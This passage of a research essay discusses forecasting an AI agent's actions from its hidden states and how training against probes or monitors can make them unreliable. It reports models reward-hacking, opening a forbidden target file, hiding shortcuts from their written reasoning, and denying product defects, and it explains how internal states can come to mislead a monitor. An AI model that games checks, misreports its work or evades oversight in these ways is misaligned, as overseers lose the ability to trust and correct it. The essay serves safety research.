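3. Compare the results with those of a forecaster that sees only the task, and with those of a reader of the agent's written reasoning.
4. Restart the agent many times from the same points, in a copy of the environment, and count how often the action follows.

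The restarts show whether the forecast was poor or the outcome was still undetermined. If the agent deletes the backup in 10 of 20 continuations, 50% is the best possible forecast, and better training of the states wouldn't improve it. If the agent deletes it in 19 of 20 and the forecaster gave a probability of 10%, either the state lacked the information or the forecaster failed to use it.

This test takes a lot of computation. Bigelow and colleagues generated 1.77 billion tokens to map 100 multiple-choice questions for two small models. Developers would therefore have to restart agents at only a few selected points. Consequential actions are rare in ordinary work, so developers would also need staged tasks in which such actions are tempting.

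## Could training teach a model to mislead the forecaster?

It could, if developers penalise an agent whenever the forecaster predicts bad behaviour. The agent can reduce that penalty by behaving better, but also by developing internal states that the forecaster can no longer use to predict its behaviour. Rewarding predictable states doesn't create this incentive to mislead, and penalising behaviour that the forecaster failed to predict counteracts it. Nobody appears to have tested this on a forecaster. In the closest experiments, which trained language models against probes, the original probe often became unreliable, but a newly fitted one could usually still detect the property that the original was built to detect.

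### Three kinds of pressure

Suppose that deleting the backup earns the disk-cleaning agent 1 point, because it frees a lot of space, while leaving the backup alone earns nothing. A few commands earlier, a forecaster reads the agent's state and estimates the probability $p$ of a deletion. Developers could add one of three penalties to the agent's training:

- **A penalty on unpredictable states** grows with the error in forecasting the states, as in next-latent prediction. It doesn't refer to deletions or to anything else the agent does.
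- **A penalty on surprises** is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what the agent then did. After a deletion, $q = p$, and otherwise $q = 1-p$.
- **A penalty on bad forecasts** is $2p$, whatever the agent then does.

The table shows the agent's reward after each penalty. It assumes the states are equally predictable in all three rows, so it leaves out the size of the penalty on unpredictable states.

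| What the agent does | Forecast chance of deletion | Reward with penalty on unpredictable states | Reward with penalty on surprises | Reward with penalty on bad forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the backup, and its state shows this | 90% | 1 | 0.89 | −0.80 |
| Deletes the backup, but its state doesn't show this | 10% | 1 | −1.30 | 0.80 |
| Leaves the backup alone | 10% | 0 | −0.11 | −0.20 |

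With a penalty on unpredictable states, the agent gains nothing from having states that don't match its conduct. Its states may still leave out the deletion, for example because they are filled with slowly changing background details, but that would be accidental. If the forecaster doesn't know the action, training may also favour states in which abrupt decisions show up only faintly, as with straightening. This effect applies equally to harmless decisions, and the agent's ordinary training works against it, because the agent needs the state to produce its next command.

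A penalty on surprises lowers the agent's reward when its conduct differs from the forecast. Under this penalty, the best option in the table is to delete the backup openly, so warnings become more reliable but the agent becomes no safer. Saanum and colleagues' reward for actions that are easy to predict from earlier actions is an incentive of this kind. The forecaster has to keep learning during training, because a penalty based on a fixed forecaster would reward the agent for behaving as it used to. The penalty also applies only where developers compare forecasts with conduct, so an agent that acted differently in use would not be penalized.

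A penalty on bad forecasts rewards the gap, for the following reasons:

1. The penalty depends only on the forecast, and the forecast depends only on the state.
2. The hidden deletion and the untouched backup produce the same forecast, so they carry the same penalty.
3. The deletion earns 1 point more. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't alter this, because it changes both rows by the same amount.
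4. A heavier penalty does widen the difference between open and hidden deletion. With weight $\lambda$, the hidden version is better by $\lambda(0.9 - 0.1)$.

This shows what the objective rewards, but training may produce something else. The penalty may work as intended if the agent can easily stop deleting backups but can't easily change its states without changing its plans.

Developers could also combine the penalties on surprises and on bad forecasts. The rewards in the three rows would then be −0.91, −1.50 and −0.31, so leaving the backup alone would get the highest reward. But if developers can recognise deletions well enough to train a forecaster on them, they could penalise the deletions directly.

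### Training against probes

Models can learn to evade activation monitors during training. However, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites evidence that training with a lie detector can also make models genuinely honest, depending on the set-up.

One important choice is how the monitor's score enters training. In November, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, published a detailed comparison. As Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, training can lower a probe's average score in two ways. If $s$ is the score for a text $\tau$ that the model writes with probability $\pi_\theta(\tau)$, then

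$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}\big[s\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s\big],$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters $\theta$ has the most effect. The first term makes the model less likely to write high-scoring texts. The second lowers the score of a text that stays the same, which can open a gap between states and conduct directly. Developers can remove the second term by blocking the gradient through the score, much like the stop-gradient in next-latent prediction. The model's states will still shift as it learns, so blocking the gradient reduces the risk without removing it.

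Fel and colleagues tested both versions on cheating. Qwen3.5-9B had to reach a target number by combining given numbers, but the prompt gave only a range that contained the target. The exact target was in a file that the model was instructed not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then read a score for cheating from the model's hidden states and subtracted it from the reward. Every version of this nearly eliminated the cheating, and honest solutions rose to between 96% and 98%. The change carried over to chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, which the model hadn't seen in training.

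In a second experiment, they trained two models, Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B that lacked its usual refusals, to stop giving harmful answers. Here the internal score was the main training signal, alongside a term that kept each model close to its original behaviour.

The table shows how well probes worked afterwards. The cheating figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on cheating and the accuracy on permitted actions. The harmful-answer figures are AUROC. Guessing would give 0.5 on both measures.

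| Probe | Cheating | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe before training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Original probe, gradients through the score | 0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Original probe, no gradients through the score | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
| New linear probe, gradients through the score | 0.97–0.98 | 0.84–0.86 |

Training with gradients through the score made the original probe unreliable, but a new probe could still detect the information. After a longer run of 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87.

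A further test supports the view that the gradients caused the damage. The researchers started with a training method that scored the text with an unchanged copy of the model, then added a penalty whose gradients passed through a probe on the model's own states. This cut the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. However, the harmful-answer experiments used only one run per setting.

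New linear probes worked in most of the other settings too. When the researchers trained language models not to become sycophantic (too inclined to agree with the user), the original measure fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new probe scored perfectly. Exceptions appeared in a test on bird photographs, which aimed to stop a classifier from relying on the background. Some penalties left even a new nonlinear probe unable to detect the background in the last layer. With one method for removing a concept from a middle layer, a new linear probe scored 0.59 while a nonlinear one scored above 0.98. Developers who check a model with only one type of probe could wrongly conclude that it no longer represents a concept.

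These results are less reassuring for forecasters than they look. The monitoring tests on cheating used recordings of the model from before training, because the trained model hardly cheated any more. The tests therefore show that the model still represented cheating when it processed an old example, but not that a probe would catch a trained model that still cheated. Honesty also earned as much reward as cheating, because the target was always the lowest number in the range and the model could learn this. In the backup example, the harmful act earns more, so the incentive to keep the act and change the internal states is stronger.

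### Does it help to keep updating the probe?

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports experiments in which gradients flowed through probes that provided the main training signal. The researchers compared probes with fixed weights to probes they updated after every change to the model. With fixed probes, the scores improved but the model's answers remained quite harmful. Training with updated probes greatly reduced harmful answers, and a similar method made Qwen3-14B more honest when a prompt pressed it to lie.

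The trained models rarely refused and often reinterpreted harmful requests as harmless ones. When asked how to make a bomb, one model described a "bomb dish" and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Probes newly fitted to the trained models detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as probes on the original models.

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmlessness experiment with the updated probes. They also found that harmful answers declined and that new probes worked, but the original probe deteriorated whether or not they updated the training probe. For an overseer, the main point of both studies is that a monitor from before training may fail even when training has improved the model's behaviour.

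They differ on which method is better. Fel and colleagues' own approach, which rewarded low scores from an unchanged copy of the model, reduced the average harmfulness score to 0.01, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for the updated probes. But the model trained this way also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 2% to 10% for the updated probes. With much longer training, the model's answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low for harmfulness but were useless.

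Both studies challenge the stricter rule proposed in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025), that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produces it or on the technique they use to inspect that process. Mowshowitz argues that developers who break this rule lose their ability to see misbehaviour when they most need it. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid next-latent prediction, which trains the states that a monitor reads. The backup example suggests that such a ban is broader than necessary, because the danger comes mainly from rewarding states that look harmless.

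### What happened at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get a high reward without doing the task properly.

In results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. An overseer who counted only the words associated with shortcuts would have concluded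 that the model was improving.

In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the decline. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Such accidents have happened with chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that they can mislead developers about current models, and that later models could inherit the problem if developers start training them on the affected models' reasoning.

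Forecasts could also enter training by accident. Suppose developers run the forecaster during reinforcement learning and stop the disk-cleaning agent whenever it raises an alarm. If a stopped run earns no reward, the alarm penalizes the agent for forecasts of bad behavior, even though nobody added that penalty to the training objective. Discarding flagged runs before the next round of training creates similar pressure. Developers who want a reliable forecaster therefore have to check how its alarms affect training, as well as what the objective contains.

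### Safeguards for a forecaster

If developers want to use a forecast in training, they can have a **frozen reader** produce it. A frozen reader is an unchanging copy of a model that processes the agent's text and supplies the hidden states for scoring. (In the experiments with fixed probes, only the probe stayed the same while the model changed.) Fel and colleagues found that frozen readers preserved the original probe about as well as blocking gradients did. A frozen reader also produced the best results on the chess puzzles, with 71% honest solutions compared with 48% to 60% for scores from the agent's own states.

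A forecaster would lose more information by reading a frozen copy instead of the agent itself than a probe for harmful answers would. Whether an answer is harmful can usually be judged from its text, but a plan to delete a backup may exist only in the agent's own states until the agent writes the command. The copy's states show only what the text suggests will happen next. Developers might therefore use a frozen copy for training and reserve forecasts from the agent's own states for monitoring.

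Another option is a **held-out monitor**, which developers never use for training. They could build two forecasters from different data and layers, use one during training and set the other aside. If the first predicts fewer deletions while the second doesn't, the first has probably become unreliable. Choosing another layer isn't enough by itself, because in the harmful-answer experiments a penalty at layer 19 weakened the original probes from about layer 6 onward. A forecaster that reads only the agent's actions and their results would be a more independent check. Developers also have to limit how often they consult the held-out monitor when choosing between training runs, because repeatedly keeping the model with the best forecasts is a form of training on those forecasts.

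**Refitting after training** worked well for probes, and in one respect it is easier for forecasters, because forecasts of states and actions need no labelled examples. But developers can't reuse old recordings as Fel and colleagues did, because what happens after step 35 of an old run depends on which agent continues from there, whereas a text that describes cheating does so whichever model reads it. Developers would have to restart the newly trained agent from step 35 and observe what it does. They would also need enough cases in which that agent still misbehaves, and these may be rare.

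The last option is **further training to restore monitorability**. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its written reasoning carries information about what it then does. For each prompt $x$, the model produces $n$ pairs of reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$. The reward for a pair is

$$r_i = \frac{\log p_i - \log \bar p_i}{|o_i|}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of output $o_i$ after the reasoning $z_i$ that came with it, $\bar p_i$ is the output's average probability across the $n$ pieces of reasoning, and $|o_i|$ is the output's length. The first term is high when the output is unsurprising given the reasoning, so it penalises surprises, with the model as its own forecaster. The second term compares the output's probability after its own reasoning with its probability after the reasoning from other attempts, which prevents the model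 from earning the reward by giving the same output every time. The full method concentrates on the least informative reasoning and limits changes in how outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. It uses no labels of bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't reward the model for looking harmless.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on two models whose reasoning earlier training had made misleading:

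| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: solutions that pass only the visible tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: share of these that a monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding: false alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer service: denials of a known product defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer service: share of these that a monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The models behaved better, and monitors caught more of the remaining misconduct. Rewarding longer reasoning didn't have the same effect. On the coding task, it raised the share of bad solutions caught to only 3.9%. Even after the full method, the monitor missed nearly two-thirds of the bad solutions.

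A third experiment is closer to forecasting. The researchers stopped a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model partway through its reasoning and used a linear probe on its latest hidden state to predict whether the eventual answer would be unsafe. The model had not previously learned to hide anything. On three sets of harmful requests, further training raised the probe's balanced accuracy from 71.4% to 80.2% (HarmBench), 74.1% to 77.1% (StrongREJECT) and 68.5% to 73.6% (SORRY-Bench). This is evidence that training can make states more informative about future conduct without using a forecaster's alarms. However, the scores pool many different requests, so the probe may partly be recognising which requests tend to lead to unsafe answers.

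Developers could adapt this objective to a forecaster by replacing the written reasoning with the agent's hidden state at an earlier step, and rewarding states that carry information about later actions. Nobody appears to have tried this. It would take a lot of compute for long agent runs, because developers would have to sample and score many alternative continuations. Anwar and colleagues also leave open how well the gains would survive continued training or deliberate attempts at evasion, so developers would need to test the forecaster again after every later round of training.
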